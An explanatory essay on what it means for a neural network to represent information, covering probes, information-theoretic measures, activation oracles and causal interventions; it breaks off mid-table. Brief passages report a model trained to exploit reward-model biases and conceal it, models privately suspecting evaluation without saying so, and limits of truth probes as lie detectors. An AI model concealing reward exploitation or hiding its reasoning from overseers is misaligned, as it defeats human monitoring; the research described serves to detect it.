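# What it means for a neural network to represent a fact or a world model

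## What is claimed when a network is said to represent something

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. This process produces many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies those intermediate numbers, often report that a network "represents" some property of its input, such as the part of speech of a word or the position of a disc on a game board. They also write that networks "know" facts, "believe" statements or "have a world model". Some of these claims are stronger than others, and evidence can support a weaker claim without establishing a stronger one. Philosophers of mind have long argued about what it takes for a physical state to be about something else, and some now apply that work to neural networks.

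### How an input becomes an output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model receives the string "so long and thanks for" and returns a probability for every word that might follow, including 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again.

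The text is first split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is turned into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the layer below. The list that a layer computes for a given input is an activation, and a single position in the list is a neuron or unit. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an operation called attention, which updates the list for one token using information from the lists for other tokens. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, give the example of the word "bank", whose numbers attention can shift towards the meaning "riverbank" when "river" and "jumped into" are nearby. After the last layer, one more function turns the final list into probabilities for the next word.

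What each layer computes depends on the model's parameters, most of which are called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. They start as random numbers, so the model produces gibberish at first. Training shows the model a stretch of text without its last word, compares the model's prediction with the true word, and adjusts all the parameters to make the true word slightly more probable. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the adjustments. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this procedure as "guessing, checking, and updating".

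After training, a network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations are computed anew for each input. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. Most claims about what a network represents concern activations, though a claim that it "knows" a fact usually also implies that training has left something lasting in the weights.

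This procedure doesn't specify what any activation should stand for. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, wrote that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". Researchers sometimes discover one by accident. In 2017 OpenAI trained a network to predict the text of product reviews one character at a time. According to CSET, the researchers then noticed that part of the network was extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, though they had never trained it to. It is natural to say that this network represents sentiment.

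### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. A map's vehicle is the lines on paper, and its content is the territory they are about. In OpenAI's review network, the vehicle is the part of the network that the researchers found, and the content is whether the review is favourable or unfavourable.

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both the part of a network that represents something and the thing it represents. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found both uses within single papers. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues wrote that features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but also used the word for parts of dogs, as in "dog related features, including heads".

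Distinguishing vehicle from content separates two research questions. Whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content, which one would investigate by varying the images. Whether it does so with one neuron or a pattern across many, and in which layer, is a question about the vehicle, which requires looking inside the network. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other. For example, biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog's snap at its prey, but *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) recounts how they still dispute what exactly its activity represents.

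The vehicle is seldom a single neuron. One neuron may respond to several unrelated properties, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that this has led many researchers to look for directions in activation space instead. Activation space treats a list of *d* numbers as a point in *d* dimensions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that vehicles could be sets of points in such a space, an idea that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up.

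Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the most explicit version. Cut the network at some layer. The part below the cut turns an input *s* into an activation *h(s)*, and the part above turns *h(s)* into the output *S(s)*. Now take a task *D*, meaning a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is, and collect the activations for all of them:

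*h(D) = { h(s) : s in D }*

Harding treats this whole collection, the pattern of activations, as the vehicle. Starting from a collection makes sense because a single list of numbers doesn't show how it would have differed for a different input, and without that comparison we can't tell which property it tracks.

A network might represent an object, a property such as "plural", or a proposition such as "Paris is the capital of France". Only propositions can be true or false, so the difference matters when people talk about a network's beliefs.

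### The thin sense and the thick sense

In machine learning, "representation" often just means "activation". A 2015 article by LeCun and colleagues, which helped to define deep learning, called its techniques "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation", and Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this passage as typical of the field. Engineers do distinguish good representations from bad ones, but they count both as representations. Bengio, Courville and Vincent, quoted in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), describe representation learning as the search for transformations of the data that make useful information easier to extract.

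In the thin sense, as Baker and colleagues define it, any non-constant function of the data represents the data. By the same standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This definition is harmless, and even useful, for someone who only wants to compare or compress activations. But it barely narrows down what an activation represents. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so in the thin sense it represents all three. The thin sense also leaves no room for error, because an activation represents whatever it carries information about.

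Cognitive scientists use "representation" in a thicker sense, to mean an internal state whose content helps explain why a system succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails. Harding imagines a case in which BERT, a language model from Google, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. If that explains the error, BERT has a state that stands for a word's part of speech, and it rejected the sentence because that state had the wrong value for "waltzes". BERT's activations represent the sentence in the thin sense whether or not the researcher is right.

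So a thick claim can be false, which makes it worth testing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers the main rival explanation, that a language model works like a huge look-up table and retrieves memorised answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives correct answers without any state that stands for a quantity and enters into a calculation, but it contains no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman argues that language models go beyond such tables in at least some cases. He also quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint about the thin sense, that the theory is "utterly vacuous" if every causal step between input and output is a representation.

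Even the thick sense implies nothing about consciousness or understanding. Harding and Yetman are both describing states of a network's components, comparable to the unconscious processes that detect edges in human vision, and Yetman explicitly leaves open whether language models have beliefs or knowledge.

A problem arises when a study measures representation in the thin sense and draws a conclusion in the thick sense. Landau and Keren find this problem in the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. Huh and colleagues checked whether different networks treated the same pairs of inputs as similar. Agreement rose as networks grew larger and more capable, even between image networks and text networks, and they proposed that the networks are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren accept "representation" as a name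 for what was measured, but they object that similar geometry does not determine what either network's activations are about, and a claim about reality needs an account of that. Gröger and colleagues (2026) have since questioned the measurement itself. They showed that larger networks offer more room for chance agreement, and much of the reported convergence disappeared when they corrected for it, although some more local agreement remained.

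Harding proposes three criteria for the thick sense, which serve as a first sorting of the available tests:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding offers the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Some are less secure than others. Yetman keeps similar criteria for information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that correct and incorrect representations do not correspond neatly to success and failure.

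### A ladder of claims

Representation in Harding's sense is one of several claims that researchers make about the inside of a network. An example shows how these claims differ. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the researchers, the model reached the answer, Austin, through an internal step corresponding to "Texas", although the prompt never mentions Texas. A researcher could describe such a case with any of the five verbs below, which are ordered roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

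| Verb | What it claims | In the Dallas case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| encodes | A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a property from activations, can recover the information. | A probe can recover "Texas" from the activations. |
| uses | The output depends on that information. | Putting the pattern for "California" in place of the one for "Texas" changes the city that the network names. |
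| models | An internal state corresponds to the state of the process that produced the data. | The activations mirror how cities, states and capitals are related, well beyond this one pair. |
| knows | The network has the fact right, and not by luck or through one lucky phrasing. | Austin comes out ahead of Houston however one words the question. |
| believes | An internal state marks a statement as true or false and guides what the network does. | Some state marks "Austin is the capital of Texas" as true, and flipping it changes what the network goes on to write about Texas. |

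The claims that a network contains information, that it uses that information, and that it represents the world each need their own evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that recovering information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. It also makes the less familiar point that even a neat mapping between internal states and states of the world does not show that the network represents the world, since two networks can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of the input.

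Whether a network "encodes" something also depends partly on how the information is read. The signals that leave the retina contain the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but no simple probe could recover it, and the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. Baker and colleagues therefore put a level they call "usable" between carrying information and using it. Information is usable if it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later stages could read, or both. Whether a format is usable depends on what is reading it, so a claim that a network encodes something is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe.

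The ladder is only rough. Philosophers ordinarily treat knowledge as more demanding than belief, because a person can believe something false but can't know it. In research on networks, this order tends to be reversed. Researchers often say a network knows something because it answers correctly, whereas saying it believes something commits them to a particular internal state with a particular function. A network could also well know some facts about Texas without containing anything that deserves to be called a model.

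### Why the wording matters

How strong a claim about a network's internals needs to be depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to adapt a trained network to a new task needs only the claim that the network "encodes" the relevant information. If that information is in a convenient format, the new training can use it, whether or not the original network did.

Saying what a network represents also commits us to predictions about new inputs. Suppose that BERT rejects the sentence about waltzes because a state for part of speech has the wrong value. Then we should expect similar mistakes in untried sentences with other words that can be either noun or verb. We would have no reason to expect them if BERT only had a quirk about that one string of words. Harding imagines a similar case in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, reads "she" as the patient and "he" as the doctor in otherwise identical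 sentences. Anyone who concludes that the model represents doctors as male is predicting how it will handle many other texts.

Researchers can control a network by editing its activations only if they find information that the network uses. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" and replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". The answer changed from "large" to "little". If the model had encoded the idea of an antonym without using it, the edit would not have changed the answer.

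Loose wording can do the most damage when people are deciding whether to trust a model. Many researchers hope to catch a deceptive model by comparing its output with what it internally represents as true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to recover from a model's activations whether a statement was true. But the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose critique Williams and colleagues summarise, found that these probes often detected properties that correlated with truth in the training examples but did not do so reliably in other material. A developer who took the title at face value might use such a probe as a lie detector and treat the absence of a warning as a sign of honesty.

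## Recovering information from a network's activations

A network encodes a property if a probe can recover it from the activations. Probes are easy to train and often succeed, but a success is much harder to interpret.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT encodes parts of speech. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run many sentences through BERT and save the activation for each word at one layer.
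2. Label each word with its part of speech. Linguists have already done this for large collections of text.
3. Train the probe on most of these pairs. BERT's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the probe on new sentences, and compare its score with that of a crude guess, such as always choosing the commonest label.

The simplest probe is a linear probe. For two labels, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *h*, written *w · h + b*, and turns the sum into a probability. This amounts to looking for a flat boundary in activation space with one label on each side. A small neural network can also serve as a probe and find boundaries with more complicated shapes.

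The probe receives only the activation for one word, so its score can show whether that activation includes information from the rest of the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) discusses the word "blind", which is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". A probe can tell the two uses apart only if BERT has added information about the neighbouring words to the activation for "blind".

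Probes also work on other kinds of network. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. One probe identified the speaker from the activation for a single moment of audio, with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer, averaged over speakers. Always guessing the most common speaker would be right about 0.4% of the time. Another probe identified speech sounds with 70.3% accuracy.

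### Measuring the information in bits

Those two percentages are hard to compare, because there are more speakers than speech sounds and some sounds are much commoner than others. Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring information in bits instead. Let *Z* be the property. Its entropy is our average uncertainty about it before we look at the activation:

*H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)*

The conditional entropy *H(Z|h)* is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount that the activation tells us about the property:

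*I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)*

Nobody can calculate *H(Z|h)* directly, since that would require the true probability of every label given every activation. But a probe supplies an estimate of those probabilities, *q(z|h)*. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of *−log₂ q(z|h)* for the correct label, so the loss is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The loss has two components:

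*loss = H(Z|h) + average KL(p‖q)*

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as *H(Z|h)*, which gives a lower bound on the information:

*I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss*

For example, two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of about 0.87 has a loss of 0.2 bits, so the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the property. They may carry more, because some of the loss may come from the probe's own mistakes. If the probe fails and its loss is 1 bit, we can conclude only that the activations carry at least zero bits, so the information may still be present.

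Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English parts of speech at 3.61 bits. Their probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carried at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, or about 94% of the total.

The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complex it is, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks as probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because they thought a powerful one might learn the task on its own rather than reveal what the network had done.

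### The sentence already contains the information

The same paper then undermines the whole approach. BERT computes its activations from a sentence *s* and from nothing else that varies. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information about a property but can't add any. If *h* stands for all of a layer's activations for the sentence, then:

*I(Z;s) ≥ I(Z;h)*

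Now suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because there are vastly more possible lists of real numbers than sentences, although they set aside the limited precision of actual computers. One could then, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from its activations. Reconstruction is also a kind of processing, so the inequality holds in the other direction too. Under this assumption, BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence.

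This holds for any network that keeps its inputs distinct, as a network with random weights almost always does. It also holds for facts about the world. The name "Paris" determines the city's latitude, so by this measure the name contains the latitude, even for a reader who has never seen a map. Mutual information doesn't measure the knowledge or effort needed to get from the name to the latitude. A perfect probe could rebuild the sentence from the activations and parse it from scratch, so we would learn something about English from its success but nothing about BERT.

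Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. They suggest studying "ease of extraction" instead, meaning how easily a probe can recover the information, but they do not offer a measure of it.

### Separating the network's work from the probe's

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect probes that learn a task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The network's training did not involve these labels, so a probe can score well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its high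 score on the real task is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the random task is too unlike language. A word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but its random label never changes. The best probe for such a task is a look-up table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for any new word. If 5% of the test words are new and the guess is wrong for 80% of them, the table scores 96% without learning anything. Probes that are bad at memorising therefore score higher on selectivity, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

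The two camps also disagree about a result on ELMo, an earlier language model. With a linear probe, parts of speech were easier to predict from ELMo's second layer than from its context-free input layer, but with a probe that had one hidden layer, they were not. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that the more powerful probe was misleading. Pimentel and colleagues reply that it was not powerful enough, and that the linear probe only showed that the information was more accessible in the second layer. That seems right, but most people who use probes want to know about accessibility, since Pimentel and colleagues' theorem already settles the question of total information.

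Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accessibility by how much data a probe needs. In their setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed. Both people then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

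Sending 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds takes 1,000 bits without compression. If a probe trained on one set of activations reaches a loss of 0.2 bits per label after 100 labels, the total is about 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. If a probe trained on another set needs 500 labels to reach the same loss, the total is about 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much easier to learn from the first set of activations. Voita and Titov found that accuracy could be similar for real and random labels, but description length differed between them.

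Another way to avoid the data-processing argument is to limit who is reading. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. They then ask how far the activation reduces the lowest loss that any member of the family can achieve:

*I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)*

Here *H_V(Z)* is the lowest loss without the activation and *H_V(Z|h)* is the lowest loss with it. The difference between them, unlike mutual information, can increase with processing. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a linear probe can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. On this account, a network can make information easier to use by changing its format, even though it adds none.

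Researchers who try to estimate mutual information often measure something closer to usable information. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory BERT can't do worse, because one could identify the word from BERT's activation and then look up its fastText list. Yet BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. The results below include one where BERT did worse and one for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

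| Task | Entropy of the labels (bits) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | BERT's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Parts of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Parts of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency labels, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The Turkish figure shows that a probe trained on about 38,000 words could learn the task more easily from fastText than from BERT. It can't be a difference in information, because such a difference could not have that sign.

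A similar puzzle appears in wav2vec2. In Shen and colleagues' data, a linear probe identified the speaker with 70.4% accuracy at the third layer, 45.7% at the sixth and 94.5% at the twelfth. The upper layers compute everything from the layers below them, so the middle layers must still have held the speaker's identity, either spread over many moments of audio or in a format that a linear probe reads badly.

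To find out what training contributed, researchers can run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does* and found that probes could predict grammatical labels surprisingly well from untrained networks. Trained networks had a clearer advantage when the probes had less training data. This fits the data-processing argument, because a random network preserves its input and a probe with enough examples can learn to predict the labels from it. A careful study needs an untrained baseline to show what training added and a control task to detect memorisation by the probe, because neither test does both.

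### Predicting activations from properties

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't measure how much of an activation's variation is due to the property. For example, an activation might have 768 numbers, one of which is always 1 for one speaker and −1 for another, while the rest vary by hundreds for other reasons. A probe could identify the speaker every time from that one number, even though the speaker would account for almost none of the variation.

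Shen and colleagues measure this by reversing the direction. Their "encoding probe" starts from properties that a person can interpret and predicts the activation. For speech, the properties included the identity of the speaker, the speech sound and acoustic measurements such as pitch. A linear regression predicts the activations from all of them together, and the score is the proportion of variance that it fails to explain:

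*unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²*

They then remove one set of properties, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises. A large rise means the set explained variance that the other properties could not.

The results differed sharply from those of ordinary probes. In the basic version of wav2vec2, speaker identity contributed less than either acoustics or speech sounds, although it was easier to decode. The contrast was greatest in a version further trained to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing speech sounds from the regression hardly changed the unexplained variance, while removing the speaker raised it almost to 1. The activations there varied almost entirely with the speaker, yet an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from them with better than chance accuracy.

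The encoding probe also helps separate properties that tend to occur together. Since many words are nearly always nouns, a probe for nouns might just be recognising words. To control for this, Hewitt and colleagues introduced "conditional probing" in 2021, which compares a probe given both the activation and the word with one given only the word. An encoding probe can control for several such overlaps at once. Shen and colleagues removed grammatical properties but kept information about the words themselves. The unexplained variance still rose, in BERT as well as in the speech models, so at least some of the grammatical information was not a by-product of word identity.

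Comparisons between different properties depend heavily on how the properties are described. The researchers described each word with 100 numbers. Compressing these to 25 reduced the words' measured contribution to about 57% of its original value, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to about 29%. Comparing the same property across models is safer. A property that accounts for a small share of the variance may still be important, because later layers might depend on a small but consistent signal. Finding out whether they do requires an intervention, in which researchers change the signal and observe the output.

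### Translating activations into text

Every method described so far requires the researcher to choose a property in advance. Newer tools try to describe an activation in ordinary language. *LatentQA* introduced a version that answers open-ended questions, using a language model trained on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Researchers now often call such models activation oracles.

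The translating model is also a language model, so it can use its own knowledge to produce a plausible answer without reading much from the activation. This makes the old worry that a probe has "just learned the task" much more serious. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, its answer was a confident fabrication about memorable brand names, which had nothing to do with the request.

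Their own tool receives no question from which it could guess an answer. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the network under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Anthropic explains that nobody can check the description directly, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The researchers therefore reward the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. Before this training, they teach both models to work with ordinary summaries of text, because in some early runs without that step the descriptions degenerated into gibberish even as reconstruction improved. The trained models recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

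Good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the two models might have developed a private code instead of relying on the plain meaning of the words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a private code.

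Individual claims are less trustworthy. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the general theme right but invented a mention of a particular chronicle. This was the usual pattern. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a given claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

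The results from encoding probes suggest why reconstruction is a weak check on a description's details. If a property accounts for a tiny share of an activation's variance, a description can omit it or get it wrong with almost no effect on the reconstruction. These descriptions also fail to capture between 20% and 40% of the variance.

In one experiment, it is especially hard to separate what came from the activations from what came from the verbaliser. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed biases in the systems that score models during training. The model had also learned to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbaliser on unrelated text to describe this model's activations, and some of its descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name. That information may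 have come from the activations or from the verbaliser's own weights, which already held what the documents had taught because the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model. Verbalisers for a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the scoring systems. This difference between layers suggests that the verbaliser's background knowledge is not the whole explanation.

Evidence from outside the translation is more convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then looked for faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They also edited descriptions, turned the edited text back into activations and applied the resulting change to the running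 model. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of a half-written couplet changed the rhyme accordingly about half the time.

No such record exists for claims about what a model suspects but doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether descriptions that mentioned being evaluated became more or less frequent when they should. They counted a transcript if such a mention appeared at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. It happened in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. On one test, however, the descriptions showed suspicion in fewer cases than the model's written reasoning did, and they missed it even at tokens next to where the model had stated it.

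A simpler translator contains less information of its own that could affect the output. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe and improve the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts in an activation. It returns single tokens rather than explanations. Some of these tokens can still be spurious, so the improved version includes a step to filter them out.

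Developers want such tools because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it riskier to monitor only a model's written output. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying techniques that monitor activations directly is therefore more urgent.

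## Testing whether a network uses the information it holds

Consider a network small enough to understand completely. Its input *x* is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one. It stores *x* twice, in an activation with two coordinates, and computes its output from the second coordinate alone:

*h = (x, x)*

*y = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ = x*

A probe can tell plural from singular perfectly using either coordinate, so probing can't show which one the network uses. Setting *h₁* to zero doesn't change the output, but setting *h₂* to zero makes the output zero for every noun, so the network uses only *h₂*.

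In a real network, a property usually occupies many coordinates, and later layers combine them in complicated ways, so nobody can find an unused copy of it by looking at the weights. Researchers instead intervene by changing an activation during a run and letting the later layers continue from it.

### Removing, swapping and steering

Removal, or ablation, deletes a component of the network or a direction in activation space. To remove a direction *v*, which is a list of numbers scaled to length 1, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

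*h′ = h − (v · h) v*

Removing one direction is often not enough to erase a property, because the network may encode it along other directions too. Iterative null-space projection therefore trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer predict the property.

Swapping, or activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". One stores the activation of some component during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the usual one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. One can also swap a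 single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

*h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v*

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to an activation *h*, giving *h′ = h + αv*. A common choice for *v* is the average activation for one class minus the average for another, such as plural minus singular.

Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the output, while steering tests whether a change along the direction is sufficient to alter the output. Swapping can test either, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They compare a clean run, in which the model gives the answer of interest, with a corrupted run on a prompt that leads to a different answer. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the clean run's answer, and copying a corrupted activation into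 the clean run shows whether the original activation was necessary for that answer.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because corrupting only one changes nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that such redundancy hides components from searches that corrupt a clean run.

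### Harding's test for use

If removing a direction has no effect, the researcher may have missed another copy of the information. If it ruins the output, the researcher may have damaged something else. Harding defines use in a way that guards against both mistakes. Let *Z* be the property, *h* the activation for some input, and *a* an intervention that turns *h* into *a(h)*. The network uses the information about *Z* on that input if its output gets worse, by the task's own measure, under an intervention that meets two conditions:

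- **The ablate condition:** every successful and plausible probe *g* for *Z* becomes less certain, so that *H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))*.
- **The control condition:** for every other property *Y*, the predictions of such probes stay almost the same, so that *KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0*.

Here *H* is the entropy of the probe's prediction. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 95%, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If the intervention lowers that probability to 60%, the entropy rises to about 0.97 bits. The intervention only has to make the property harder for the probe to identify, not erase it.

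The toy network shows why the ablate condition covers every plausible probe. Setting *h₁* to zero stops a probe that reads *h₁* from detecting whether the noun is plural, but a probe that reads *h₂* can still detect this with the same certainty as before. The condition therefore fails, as it should, because the output depends only on whether the noun is plural. The unchanged output isn't evidence that the network ignores this information, only that it doesn't use the copy in *h₁*.

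The control condition prevents the opposite mistake. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose a researcher edits the activation to obscure whether the nouns are singular or plural, and this difference disappears. If the edit also disrupted what BERT encodes about the sentence's grammatical structure, that disruption could be the cause. Without the requirement that the output gets worse, the researcher would have shown only that the edit causes probes to make errors.

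Nobody can check every plausible probe. The probes stand in for the ways the later layers might extract the information, and we don't know how those layers do it. Harding suggests that the network's design can narrow the range. For instance, if everything after the activation is linear, only linear probes matter. But the later layers of a transformer are far from linear, and Harding leaves open which probes are plausible. In practice, researchers can train many probes and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones.

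Iterative null-space projection targets only linear probes, so a non-linear probe can often still recover the property afterwards. It also goes further than the ablate condition requires by making linear probes as uncertain as possible, and it disturbs any other property that shares the removed directions. Some sharing is inevitable when a network encodes more properties than its activation has coordinates. Harding recommends comparing the side effects with those of a random change of the same size. If two properties almost always occur together, it may be impossible to change one without the other, and Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them the network represents.

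Swapping between two inputs that differ only in *Z* seems to avoid these problems, but it assumes that the network represents both inputs correctly. Harding objects that this is part of what we want to find out.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns similar conditions into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an intervention changes what probes predict about the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes their predictions about other properties. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, *2CS / (C + S)*, so an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero reliability. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores to compare four methods on two language models and reports perfect completeness for its own method. That score depends on the probes the researchers trained, so the network could still hold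 a copy of the information that those probes miss.

### Brackets: decodable depth and a decisive attention link

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])", a task in which the right answer depends on a known quantity. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, which computer scientists call the top of the stack. The researchers also considered depth, which is the number of brackets currently open (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), and distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

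The basic task had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had two layers with one attention operation each, and they chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was 10 or more positions back. Linear probes recovered all three properties to some extent. Probe estimates correlated at 0.67 with the true depth but only 0.35 with the true distance. Another probe identified the top of the stack every time.

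Sharma and colleagues then removed the depth direction, which had no effect on accuracy in harder versions of the task. To test distance, they removed the subspace that the probe relied on and compared the result with removing a random subspace of the same size. To test the top of the stack, they blocked the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its partner and compared the result with blocking a random link.

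| Intervention | Fall in accuracy | Fall with a random target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing 2 distance dimensions | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| Removing 8 distance dimensions | 0.015 | 0.485 |
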